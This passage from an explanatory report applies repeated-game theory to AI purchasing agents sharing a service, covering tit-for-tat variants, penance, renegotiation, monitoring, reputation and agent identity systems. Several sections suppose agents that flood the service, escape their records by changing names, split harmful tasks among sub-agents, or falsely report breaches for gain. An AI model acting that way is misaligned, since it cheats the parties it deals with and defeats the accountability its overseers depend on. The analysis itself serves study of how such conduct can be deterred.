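Even if all these assumptions hold, the agents still have to find an equilibrium. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) presents an algorithm, based on the folk theorem, that finds one for two players in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. A player's minmax level can be found by solving a game of pure conflict between the two players, which computers can do efficiently. The agents can then follow a repeating schedule that gives each at least that level, and threaten to punish any departure from it. The algorithm applies to players who care about their long-run average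 payoff, so it doesn't directly cover those who discount the future.

But Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that with three players, finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game is as hard as finding one in a two-player game played once. That problem belongs to PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though computer scientists know no efficient general way to find it.

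Their proof adds a "kibitzer", an onlooker who comments on other people's play, to a two-player game. In each round the kibitzer names one of the players and an alternative action. If the alternative would have earned that player more in the original game, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. These payments are the only payoffs in the new game.

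Each player can avoid an expected loss by choosing its best reply in the original game, and the kibitzer can avoid one by copying a player's mix of actions. The payments add up to zero, so everyone's average payoff in equilibrium must be zero. If the two players ever departed from an equilibrium of the original game, the kibitzer could profit by naming a better action. They must therefore play such an equilibrium in every round, and any algorithm that solved the repeated game would also find an equilibrium of the original game.

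This rules out an efficient method that works for all games (assuming PPAD problems are hard), but many particular games remain easy. If three purchasing agents share a service and each one's dominant strategy is to flood it, they can agree to hold back until someone floods it, then all flood it forever. They don't need to compute a subtle punishment. The kibitzer's game is also unusual in having no shared gain to divide, although Borgs and colleagues describe a modified version that has one.

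Halpern and colleagues accepted the proof but rejected its conclusion. They argued that if the concern is real players' limited computing power, then players who might break the agreement should have the same limits. They also let players remember secret information from earlier rounds, which Borgs and colleagues had not done. With these two changes, and the standard assumption that secure public-key encryption exists, they gave a polynomial-time method for finding approximate equilibria when the number of players is fixed and δ is close enough to 1.

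Their method works because players who share a secret can punish more effectively. Suppose two agents want to keep a third out of a building with two entrances, and can stop it only if both guard the entrance it tries. If each independently picks an entrance at random, they stop the intruder a quarter of the time. If they use a secret coin toss to pick one entrance for both of them, they stop it half the time. A public coin toss would be useless, because the intruder would see it and use the other entrance.

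The players begin by following a fixed schedule of moves. If one of them departs from it, the others become punishers and use their moves to send each other public encryption keys, with some actions standing for 0 and others for 1. One punisher then picks a random number and sends it to the rest in encrypted form. The punishers use this number to generate a long series of joint moves that look random to anyone who doesn't know it. The offender sees every move but can't decrypt the messages in a reasonable time, so it can't predict what the punishers will do next.

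Sharing a secret also makes the punishment easier to compute. Borgs and colleagues showed that when punishers randomise independently, it is hard even to approximate how low they can force a third player's payoff. When they can coordinate their random choices, linear programming gives the answer efficiently. In the kibitzer's game, the two players can use a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a joint random plan that neither player gains by departing from, and it is much easier to find.

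Halpern and colleagues also found a version that is approximately subgame perfect, with punishments that end after a set time and encryption keys that players regularly replace. In both versions, players send keys through their moves, which is slow. Even a compact modern key has 256 bits, so sending it would take 256 rounds with two actions available. At δ = 0.99, the game has only about an 8% chance of continuing that long. AI agents that can exchange encrypted messages outside the game could send the key before the next round.

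## Punishment, mistakes and the return to cooperation

Grim trigger makes no allowance for accidents. If each purchasing agent has a 1% chance of exceeding its limit by mistake in any round, two grim-trigger agents cooperate for about 50 rounds on average and then never again. One mistake can do almost as much damage when both agents use tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, even though that strategy looks more forgiving.

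### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose two agents are cooperating, each copying the other's previous move, when A's software retries some failed requests and so A defects once. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and they keep alternating this way. A's payoffs run 3, 0, 3, 0 and B's run 0, 3, 0, 3, so each averages 1.5 per round instead of the 2 they would get if both kept cooperating.

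B would do better to overlook the mistake. At δ = 0.8, it expects 10 points from the next round onwards if it does so, and about 8.3 if it retaliates. The threat to retaliate therefore isn't credible, so two tit-for-tat players are not in a subgame perfect equilibrium here.

A further mistake may end the feud or make it worse. If the agent whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both return to cooperation. If the other agent defects by accident, both defect until the next mistake. In an endless game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each cell of the payoff table, so the average payoff is again 1.5, however rare mistakes are. Molander (1985) likewise found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tiny amounts of noise drastically reduce tit-for-tat's performance. Mistakes do much less damage in short games. At δ = 0.8, a 1% error rate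 lowers the scores of two tit-for-tat players by only about 2%.

### Generosity

One remedy is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. An opponent that knows this can defect every second round, earning an average payoff of 2.5 per round while the tolerant agent gets 1. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving at random.

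Let g be the chance that a generous agent cooperates after the other has defected. (It always cooperates after cooperation.) Each time its opponent cooperates, the opponent gives up 1 point and raises its chance of receiving cooperation in the next round from g to 1. Receiving cooperation is worth 2, so cooperating pays if

2δ(1 − g) ≥ 1, or g ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

The highest safe rate of forgiveness is zero at δ = 0.5 and 37.5% at δ = 0.8, and it approaches 50% as δ approaches 1.

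Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, derived a more general result for endless games. On the reference table, for any π from 1 to 2, an agent that remembers only the last round can hold every opponent's long-run average to exactly π. It does so by cooperating with these probabilities, where a is a positive number small enough to keep them all between 0 and 1:

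| Agent's own payoff in the last round | Chance that it cooperates | With π = 2 and a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 − (2 − π)a | 1 |
| 0 | 1 − (3 − π)a | 1/2 |
| 3 | πa | 1 |
| 1 | (π − 1)a | 1/2 |

The last column shows generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate of 1/2. Its opponent averages a payoff of 2 whether the opponent cooperates, defects or mixes the two. Boerlijst and colleagues note the drawback that the opponent then has no reason to prefer cooperating over defecting.

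An agent could forgive slightly less often than the highest safe rate, so that its opponent strictly prefers to cooperate. But if both agents do this, neither wants to retaliate, because each would do better by forgiving every time. Retaliation between two generous agents is credible only at exactly the highest safe rate, where an agent does equally well by retaliating or forgiving.

### Contrition and win-stay lose-shift

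In contrite tit-for-tat, agents keep track of who is in the wrong. An agent defects only when it is in good standing and the other agent isn't. If it defects in any other situation, it loses its good standing until it cooperates again. When agent A defects by mistake, agent B retaliates in the next round. A cooperates in that round, which restores its good standing, and both then cooperate.

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, needs no record of standing. An agent repeats its last move if it earned 2 or 3 and changes it if it earned 0 or 1. Suppose A defects by mistake while B cooperates, so A earns 3 and B earns 0. In the next round, A defects again and B switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

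| Strategy of both agents | A's mistake | Next round | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 0, and so on |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/2) | 3, 0 | 0, 3 or 2, 2, equally likely | 2, 2 three times in four |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Win-stay lose-shift has a mixed record in simulations. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that it did unexpectedly well in evolving populations of strategies. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that win-stay lose-shift wasn't robust. In their simulations, generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that hadn't adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat was even better against players that had.

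The payoffs may explain part of the disagreement. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* describes win-stay lose-shift as stable only when errors are rare and the benefit b of receiving cooperation is large enough relative to the cost c of giving it. A defector gains c now and loses b − c in the following round of mutual defection, so it is deterred only if δ(b − c) ≥ c. At δ = 0.8, b must be at least 2.25c, but in the reference table it is only 2c. With those payoffs, an agent that always defects against win-stay lose-shift alternates between 3 and 1, which averages the same as cooperating.

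That analysis also assumes both agents move at the same time. When they take turns, as software agents often will, every stable cooperative strategy that depends only on the last round has to randomise.

How well a strategy does also depends on the other agents in the population. Boerlijst and colleagues report that contrite tit-for-tat is as good as ordinary tit-for-tat at spreading among defectors. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift do badly among defectors until another strategy has made the population more cooperative.

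### How much punishment is enough

In the reference table, an agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so a punishment deters it only if the expected loss is at least 1. The agent loses 1 in each round of mutual defection if the game reaches that round, and δ is the chance that the game continues after each round. One round of punishment therefore has an expected loss of δ, which is too small whenever δ is below 1. Two rounds have an expected loss of δ + δ², which reaches 1 at δ ≈ 0.618. Permanent defection, the punishment grim trigger uses, is enough when δ is at least 1/2.

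The offender could instead do penance by cooperating for one round while the victim defects. It then gets 0 instead of 2, a discounted loss of 2δ, which is enough to deter defection if δ is at least 1/2. Punishment by permanent defection requires the same minimum δ, but penance lasts only one round.

| Punishment | Smallest δ that deters | Cost to offender at δ = 0.8 | Effect on victim at δ = 0.8 |
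|---|---|---|---|
| One round of mutual defection | None below 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 0.618 | 1.44 | −1.44 |
| Permanent mutual defection | 0.5 | 4 | −4 |
| One round of penance | 0.5 | 1.6 | +0.8 |

Neither agent can gain by abandoning mutual defection alone, but penance works only if the offender accepts it. Suppose the penance starts again whenever the offender refuses it. At δ = 0.8, accepting is worth 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, and refusing once is worth 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4, so the offender accepts. For any δ, the value of accepting is X = 2δ/(1 − δ). The offender accepts if X ≥ 1 + δX, which again simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

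One round of penance deters a breach but returns only 0.8 of the 2 points the victim lost. At δ = 0.8, the agents could agree on up to three rounds, which would return 1.95 points. A fourth round wouldn't work, because the offender would get 4.1 points from the start of its penance if it complied and 5 if it defected forever.

Contrite tit-for-tat is this one-round penance written as a strategy, which is why its threats are credible when those of ordinary tit-for-tat aren't.

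Mistakes are another reason to keep punishments short. In *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021), simulated players prepared their actions in advance and could revise them at random moments before a deadline. Limited retaliation increasingly outperformed permanent retaliation as the error rate rose.

### Renegotiating the punishment

The agents may also talk again after a breach. Suppose A has just defected and grim trigger now requires both to defect forever, which at δ = 0.8 is worth 5 to each. A proposes that they forget the breach and return to cooperation, which is worth 10 to each, and B gains by agreeing. But if A expects this pardon, the threat no longer deters it, because defecting is worth 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 to it, compared with 10 for keeping the agreement.

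Subgame perfection allows threats of punishment that both players would agree to abandon, because it requires only that neither player would abandon the punishment alone.

Renegotiation can also undo agreements in games with a known end. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives a two-round example in which cooperation pays each player 4 in the first round and a lone defector gets 5. The last round has a good equilibrium that pays each player 3 and a bad one that pays each 1. If the players threaten to play the bad one after a defection, and care about both rounds equally, cooperating is worth 4 + 3 = 7 and defecting is worth 5 + 1 = 6. But once the first round is over, both players prefer the good equilibrium, so a defector can expect them to agree to play it, for a total of 5 + 3 = 8. The purchasing agents' threat to stay out of a joint ordering system after a breach has the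 same weakness.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) proposed a test for whether threats survive renegotiation. An equilibrium specifies how the players continue after every possible history. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame perfect and none of these continuations gives both players a strictly higher payoff than another. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed the same definition, calling it internal consistency.

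Grim trigger is not weakly renegotiation-proof, because both players prefer its cooperative continuation to its punishment. Permanent defection meets the condition simply because it has only one continuation, so the condition can't pick out good agreements. Farrell and Maskin therefore defined a strong version, which also requires that none of an equilibrium's continuations gives both players less than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would. Some games have no equilibrium that meets this stricter condition.

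Bernheim and Ray's alternative, which always exists, compares sets of internally consistent equilibria. One set directly dominates another if it contains an equilibrium that both players prefer to one in the other set. It can also dominate indirectly through a chain of such comparisons. A set is "consistent" if it dominates every set that dominates it. The idea seems to be that players will resist moving to a rival set that is itself open to challenge. Farrell and Maskin doubted that this reasoning would persuade players if the rival set were also consistent.

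Penance passes both of Farrell and Maskin's tests on the reference table. At δ = 0.8, the agreement has these continuations:

| Continuation | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 10 |
| A does penance, then both cooperate | 8 | 11 |
| B does penance, then both cooperate | 11 | 8 |

If A asks to skip its penance, B refuses because B would lose a point. No other way of playing the game would give both A more than 8 and B more than 11.

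van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a paper published in a journal in 1989, showed that the victim can always profit from carrying out the punishment in this way. The possibility of renegotiation therefore doesn't rule out any outcome that patient players could otherwise sustain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Maskin's reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), acknowledged that early versions of their own notes had claimed otherwise. They confirmed that cooperation is renegotiation-proof for exactly the same values of δ as it is subgame perfect.

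The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable in this respect. For a general two-player game, Farrell and Maskin looked for a punishment that leaves the offender worse off than the agreement does, even with the best reply, and the victim at least as well off. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in the proof that such punishments are enough, and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*. The correction doesn't affect the penance above, which the table verifies directly.

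Punishment is harder to make profitable for the victim when two sellers of identical goods compete on price, because the seller being punished can slightly undercut the other. Farrell and Maskin calculated that patient sellers can divide the full monopoly profit in a renegotiation-proof way only if each gets at least about 32% of it. Without renegotiation, the sellers could sustain much more unequal divisions.

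All of this assumes that either agent can propose a fresh start without risk. Farrell and Maskin describe an idea of Geir Asheim's in which either player can always insist on returning to the original agreement. B could pretend to accept A's proposal, defect while A cooperates, and then invoke the old agreement. If A expects this, it won't make the proposal. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their definitions suit games with three or more players, where a smaller group could renegotiate without the rest.

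### When agents can't see what happened

The calculations so far assume that both agents know who defected. Suppose instead that neither can count the other's requests, but both can read a status page showing whether the service was overloaded. This is public monitoring: the signal is imperfect, but everybody sees the same one. (The payoffs in the table are now averages, so an agent can't work out the other's move from a single round.)

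Say the page reports an overload in 10% of rounds when both agents hold back, because other customers are busy, and in 90% when one of them floods the service. The agents agree to defect forever after the first report. At δ = 0.8, the value V of holding back satisfies

V = 2 + 0.8(0.9V + 0.1 × 5),

so V is about 8.6. Flooding the service once is worth only about 7.3, so the agreement holds. But each agent loses 1.4 of the 10 points it could have had, even though neither ever cheats. They would lose less by punishing only some overloads, chosen by a public random draw. A rate of about 36% is just enough to deter flooding and raises V to about 9.4.

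The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a similar problem among firms that see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a rival has secretly produced too much or that demand is weak. The firms can sustain collusion by competing for a set period whenever the price falls too far. Price wars then break out even when every firm has kept the agreement, but calling them off would remove the firms' reason to keep it. Such a war is also very vulnerable to renegotiation, since all the firms would gain by ending it and none has cheated.

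Punishment can be less harmful when the evidence points to a particular agent. This is why the folk theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin for public signals relies mainly on being able to tell one player's deviations from another's. If the status page identified the account that had probably caused the overload, that agent could do penance. After a false alarm, the pair would then lose 1 point for each round of punishment, instead of the 2 they lose under mutual defection.

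Under private monitoring, each agent has its own evidence and can't see the other's. Suppose both use grim trigger, and B's requests time out in the first round. B believes that A follows the agreement, so it concludes that the network probably caused the timeouts. If A noticed nothing wrong, it will keep cooperating. B then gets 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 by starting the punishment and 10 by ignoring the timeouts, so it ignores them. But if A knows that B will do this, A can flood the service without being punished. With a public signal, B would have no reason to ignore the timeouts, because it would know that A was about to defect too.

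Contrite tit-for-tat also fails when a player misperceives a move. Suppose A cooperates but B records a defection. B retaliates, believing it is still in good standing. A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn, which B also regards as unprovoked. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that the two end up feuding as two tit-for-tat players would, each thinking the other is to blame. They also designed Prudent Pavlov, a variant of win-stay lose-shift that withstands errors of both action and perception.

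Generous tit-for-tat can cope with private evidence if the agents set its forgiveness rate precisely. Suppose each agent misreads the other's move with probability e, independently each round. Cooperating now raises the chance of receiving cooperation next time by (1 − g)(1 − 2e), so an agent is indifferent between its two moves when

2δ(1 − g)(1 − 2e) = 1.

An agent that is indifferent between retaliating and forgiving doesn't need to guess what the other saw, and is willing to do whichever the strategy requires. At δ = 0.8, the required forgiveness rate falls from 37.5% without misreading to about 31% when the error rate e is 5%. Agents that misread more often have to forgive less often, because misreading already weakens the link between what an agent does and how the other treats it. With a 5% error rate, each would cooperate about 91% of the time in the long run. Above an error rate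 of about 19%, even retaliating after every apparent defection doesn't deter agents from defecting.

### What the logs would have to record

The logs that two software agents keep largely determine which of these results applies to them. The results that assume perfect observation require a log that records every request under an account that neither company can disguise, and both agents must read the same entries before their next move. Contrite tit-for-tat also requires the log to show the order of events, because retaliation can't be distinguished from a breach without knowing what came before it.

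If both agents see the same log but it shows only total traffic, they are in the situation Green and Porter modeled, and any punishment must fall on both. If the log identifies accounts, even with occasional errors, they can use penance. If each agent sees only its own response times and timeouts, monitoring is private.

A log of requests also can't show whether a breach was deliberate. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, call the chance of an accidental move the noise level. An agent can try to separate accidents from changes of policy by looking for patterns. If the other agent has followed the same rule for a hundred rounds, one exception is probably an accident, but several in a row probably aren't. This is harder with agents that choose partly at random, as language models often do. A record of both A's planned request rate and the number of requests its software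 sent would be better evidence of a retry fault, provided A's company couldn't alter the record afterwards.

Agents could try to make private evidence public by exchanging their logs. But an agent earns 3 instead of 2 while the other does penance, so it has a reason to report breaches that never happened. A log kept by the quotation service would be more reliable if the service had no stake in which agent was at fault.

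## Reputation when partners change

On a platform with thousands of purchasing agents, two that share the quotation service today may never meet again. If one floods the service, the other may never get a chance to retaliate, so any punishment would have to come from agents the offender hasn't wronged.

### Contagion

Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that agents who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even if they can't recognise one another and know only what happened in their own rounds. Each agent cooperates until it sees a defection, then defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads from partner to partner and eventually reaches the agent that started it.

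Suppose a platform pairs four agents at random in each round, and A starts defecting. Compared with cooperating throughout, A gains 1 whenever its partner is still cooperating and loses 1 whenever its partner has switched to defecting. A gains 1 in the first round. In the second round, it meets its victim again with probability 1/3. Otherwise, it meets one of the two remaining cooperators while its victim meets the other, and all four defect from then on. On balance, A does better to cooperate if δ is at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair.

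In a larger community, A can profit for longer before the defections reach it. But the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so most agents in a community of 1,000 are defecting after about ten rounds. The threshold is about 0.93 for 1,000 agents and only about 0.97 for a million.

The threat also has to be credible. An agent that has just met its first defection knows that few others have switched to defecting, and it could slow the spread by continuing to cooperate. With the payoffs in the reference table, it will defect instead because that earns it an extra point immediately. If defecting earned only slightly more than cooperating, the agent might prefer to protect the community, and the threat would not be credible. Kandori's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a lone cooperator loses a lot. Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16* that this loss has to become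 implausibly large as the community grows.

Mistakes are a bigger problem. If each agent defects by accident once in 10,000 rounds, a fixed pair can expect about 5,000 rounds before the first accident. A community of 1,000 agents can expect about ten rounds, and about ten rounds after that accident, most of its agents are defecting permanently.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) gives a way to restore cooperation after a defection has spread. After each round all the agents see the same random number, and if it is high enough they all return to cooperation. This amnesty also makes agents more willing to punish, because they gain less from slowing the spread of defection if it will soon stop anyway. With 1,000 agents and δ = 0.99, the chance of an amnesty can be about 6% a round. Ellison also showed that agents can do without the random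 number by dividing the rounds into, say, seven separate games, with rounds 1, 8, 15 and so on forming the first. A defection then spoils only one round in seven, but cooperation in those rounds never recovers.

With amnesties, cooperation stays nearly complete if mistakes are rare enough, which in a large community means very rare. At one mistake in 10,000, about a third of the time most of the 1,000 agents would still be defecting. Amnesties also do little about agents that always defect, which an open platform is likely to have, because these agents restart the contagion at once.

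People don't seem to find these equilibria. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, had groups of 14 play the reference game with payoffs multiplied by ten and δ = 0.9. They checked that contagion could sustain cooperation in groups of up to 30, and after each round they showed players a random number that could have signalled an amnesty. Players in fixed pairs cooperated 55% of the time, while those who changed partners every round cooperated 7.5% of the time, though they had started at similar rates, 48% and 43%. Groups of six made little difference.

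### Judging an agent by its record

Agents can punish more precisely if they can look up what a partner has done. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent helps those who have helped others. The simplest version is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. An agent's score rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects, and others cooperate only with agents whose score is high enough.

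This score ignores whom the agent defected against. In the following example, only an agent's last move counts, and an agent with a bad record tries to restore it by cooperating.

| Round | What happens | Record of moves only | Record of standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C defects against a cooperator | C is bad | C is bad |
| 2 | A meets C and defects, while C cooperates | A is bad, C is good | A is good, C is good |
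| 3 | A meets B and cooperates | B defects, so A gets 0 | B cooperates, so A gets 2 |

A was right to refuse C, but the record of moves shows only the refusal, so B misjudges A, while C already has a clean record. A gained 1 by refusing C but loses 2 in the next round if there is one, an expected loss of 1.6 at δ = 0.8. A would have done better to cooperate with C whenever δ is above 1/2, so agents patient enough to keep an agreement have no incentive to punish anyone who breaks it.

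The last column uses standing, as contrite tit-for-tat does between two agents, so A's refusal doesn't count against A. C gained 1 by defecting and then lost 2, so the threshold is δ = 1/2 for a community of any size, the same as for a fixed pair.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules like this in 2004. Each rule specifies whether an agent counts as good or bad in eight situations, depending on its own standing, its partner's standing and what it did. It also specifies how the agent should act in four situations, so there are 256 × 16 = 4,096 possible rules. They found eight, now known as the "leading eight", that kept cooperation high despite occasional errors and that no other way of acting could displace.

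Under all of the leading eight rules, an agent counts as good if it cooperates with a good partner and bad if it defects against one. A good agent can also defect against a bad one without losing its standing. The rules differ on the three remaining situations, including whether a good agent loses its standing if it cooperates with a bad one. It does under "stern judging" but not under "simple standing".

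These results assume that everyone agrees on who is in good standing. If B never learned of C's defection, it would think A's refusal was unprovoked and misjudge A just as image scoring does. To judge A, B also has to know C's standing at the time, which depended on the standing of C's previous partner, and so on. A shared registry could solve both problems by storing each agent's standing alongside its moves.

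Better records may not be enough, though. Duffy and Ochs told some players about a partner's past payoffs or actions, but this had little effect. Reputation has also been a weak incentive for language models in experiments.

### Names that agents can discard

An agent that can freely change its name can escape any record of its past behavior. If the other agents trust newcomers, it can flood the service under a new name every round and earn 3 each time instead of 2.

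Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. On the reference table, a newcomer could cooperate for one round while its partner defects. This is the same penance that C did, so a defector gains nothing by changing its name. But honest newcomers have to do it too. Each loses 2 points and its partner gains 1, so every arrival lowers the community's total by 1 point.

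Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one. The result applies to large communities in which players have finite lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. If players never made mistakes, a community could trust all newcomers and threaten to stop trusting newcomers after the first defection, and it would never have to carry out the threat.

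Another option is to charge for names. At δ = 0.8, a fee of 1.25 points is enough to deter defection, because a defector that needs a new name in the next round expects to pay 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 point. But the fee also keeps out an agent that expects to trade only once, since it would gain just 1 point from cooperating. Friedman and Resnick also suggested using encryption to give each participant one free name that it can't replace, without revealing the participant's identity.

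A good reputation can even make cheating more tempting. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled an agent that earns a fee f on each unit of business its customers entrust to it. It can instead steal a share θ of that business and start again with a poor reputation. A better reputation brings in more business, which raises both the fees and the amount it could steal. Let β be the value the agent puts on a payoff one period later, relative to the same payoff now. If reputations change very slowly, then a better one makes theft more tempting when

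θ > f/(1 − β).

With a fee of 6% and a stealable share of 70%, this holds at β = 0.9, where the right-hand side is 0.6, but not at β = 0.95, where it is 1.2.

Gatta and colleagues found that a deposit the agent forfeits if it cheats can remove the temptation to cheat. In one of their numerical examples, raising the deposit from nothing to 30% of the business the agent handled eliminated every case in which stealing was profitable. But deposits also tie up honest agents' money. The researchers' calculations suggest that making a cheating agent start again under a new name is generally a stronger deterrent than lowering its rating, because an agent that keeps its old name still attracts customers with its long history. They have no market data to confirm these results.

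### Model, instance or principal

It isn't obvious whose record to keep for an AI agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the underlying model from an instance, which is the model running for a particular user with its own history, tools and memory. The record could also be kept for the principal the instance acts for.

If reputation records are kept for each model, the thousands of companies using a model share one reputation. Duffy and Ochs describe a version of Kandori's theory in which one member's defection similarly marks its whole group as cheaters. If each agent makes one mistake in 10,000 rounds, a model running 1,000 agents would lose its good reputation about every ten rounds. A shared record is useful mainly for tracking faults in the model itself, such as a tendency to retry failed requests too often.

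A record for each instance is more precise, but an instance is the easiest identity to replace, because the company can start another in seconds. An agent can also create sub-agents and split a harmful task between them, so Chan and colleagues suggest IDs that link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

The principal is the natural party to punish, because it is harder to replace and collects the extra point when its agent floods the service. Chan and colleagues call linking an agent to a person or company "identity binding", and compare it to a car's licence plate. The principal's name doesn't have to be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when someone has a legitimate claim. But the name alone won't help anyone find out what went wrong, so the record should also identify the instance and the model version.

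Updates add a difficulty because a company can replace an agent's model but keep the agent's name. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes including a cryptographic hash of the model's core parameters in the agent's ID. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. B could use it to detect that A is running a different model, but not to learn whether the new model behaves differently. The hash also wouldn't change if the company kept the model but rewrote its instructions from "stay under fifty requests a minute" to "get the quotes first". The ID would need a separate hash for the instructions, and B would have to decide how much of A's old record still counts.

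### What exists in late 2026

Existing identity systems mostly establish who is making a request. OAuth, the standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another, can link an agent's actions to its user. But as Chan and colleagues note, an OAuth token works with only one service, so it can't connect an agent's conduct across several.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, standards groups have mainly treated agents as workloads (running software) rather than as users. Under the SPIFFE standard, for example, an agent receives a signed document that identifies it within an organisation's systems. A scheme called AIMS adds credentials that name the agent's owner. These credentials can help establish who was responsible for a breach, but they don't show a partner whether the agent kept its last agreement.

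Public records of conduct are more developed on blockchains. Gatta and colleagues describe x402, a payment protocol for software agents that launched in May 2025, and two proposed Ethereum standards that could work alongside it. ERC-8004, from August 2025, specifies registries for agents' identities, customers' feedback and outside checks. ERC-8183, from February 2026, would hold a customer's payment until an evaluator approves the work. ERC-8004 gives an agent a lasting name but doesn't tie that name to an accountable person or company. Its owner can therefore abandon the name after a breach, or create extra agents to write favourable reviews.

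Other ideas are still research proposals. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a marketplace could give a seller's agent signed certificates of its completed transactions. The seller would store the certificates and show them to future buyers, who would trust them if they trusted the marketplace. This works better for showing good conduct than for exposing bad conduct, because a seller has no reason to show a certificate that it cheated.

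*The Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes certificates of misbehaviour, but it lets agents create their own identities when they start up, so an agent could easily escape its certificates by creating a new identity. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) would instead bind an agent's identity cryptographically to a human's existing one. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes a registry that links commercial reputation to persistent identities for agents and the tools they use. It describes the agent economy as still lacking shared infrastructure for accountability across organisations.

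Buyers also need a reason to trust whoever issues the certificates. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

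## Whether learning agents find the cooperative equilibria

People worked out tit-for-tat, penance and the other strategies described so far. Agents that learn by trial and error would have to find these strategies for themselves, and they usually learn to defect against each other instead.

### Why independent learners defect

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "naive learner" for an agent that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own payoff and treats the other agent as a fixed part of its environment. Suppose purchasing agents A and B are naive learners that cooperate with probabilities p and q, whatever happened before. On the reference table, A's average payoff is 1 − p + 2q. A controls only p, so it raises its payoff by lowering p. B lowers q for the same reason, and both end up with a payoff of 1.

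Agents that remember the last round could do better by rewarding each other's cooperation. But the limit on generous tit-for-tat's forgiveness implies that, at δ = 0.8, A gains by cooperating only if this raises B's chance of cooperating next by more than 62.5 percentage points. B is unlikely to respond that strongly before training. If B's chances of cooperating after A cooperates and after A defects were random numbers between 0 and 1, the rise would be that large only about 7% of the time. A therefore usually learns to defect, which gives B little practice in responding to cooperation.

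Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners 50 times on the reference table with 3 subtracted from every payoff. The agents typically ended up defecting, with payoffs of about −2 a round. This agrees with a 1996 study by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites of independent learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning led language models to play greedily in every social dilemma tested.

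### Anticipating the other agent's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed a method, known as LOLA, in which an agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine A's and B's strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the next learning step it expects B to take. This leads to the update

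Δθ₁ = α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The symbol ∇₁ means the rate of change as A's strategy changes, and ∇₂ means the same for B's. A's learning step has size α, and A expects B's to have size η. The first term is the naive update. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ is how much A would gain from each possible change in B's strategy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how A's strategy affects the changes B wants to make. Their product moves A towards strategies that will lead B to learn to do what benefits A.

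Suppose B cooperates with probability q in every round. A cooperates with probability p in the first round and whenever B has just defected, and with probability p + r when B has just cooperated. At δ = 0.8, the average payoffs are

A: 1 − p − 0.8rq + 2q  
B: 1 − q + 2p + 1.6rq.

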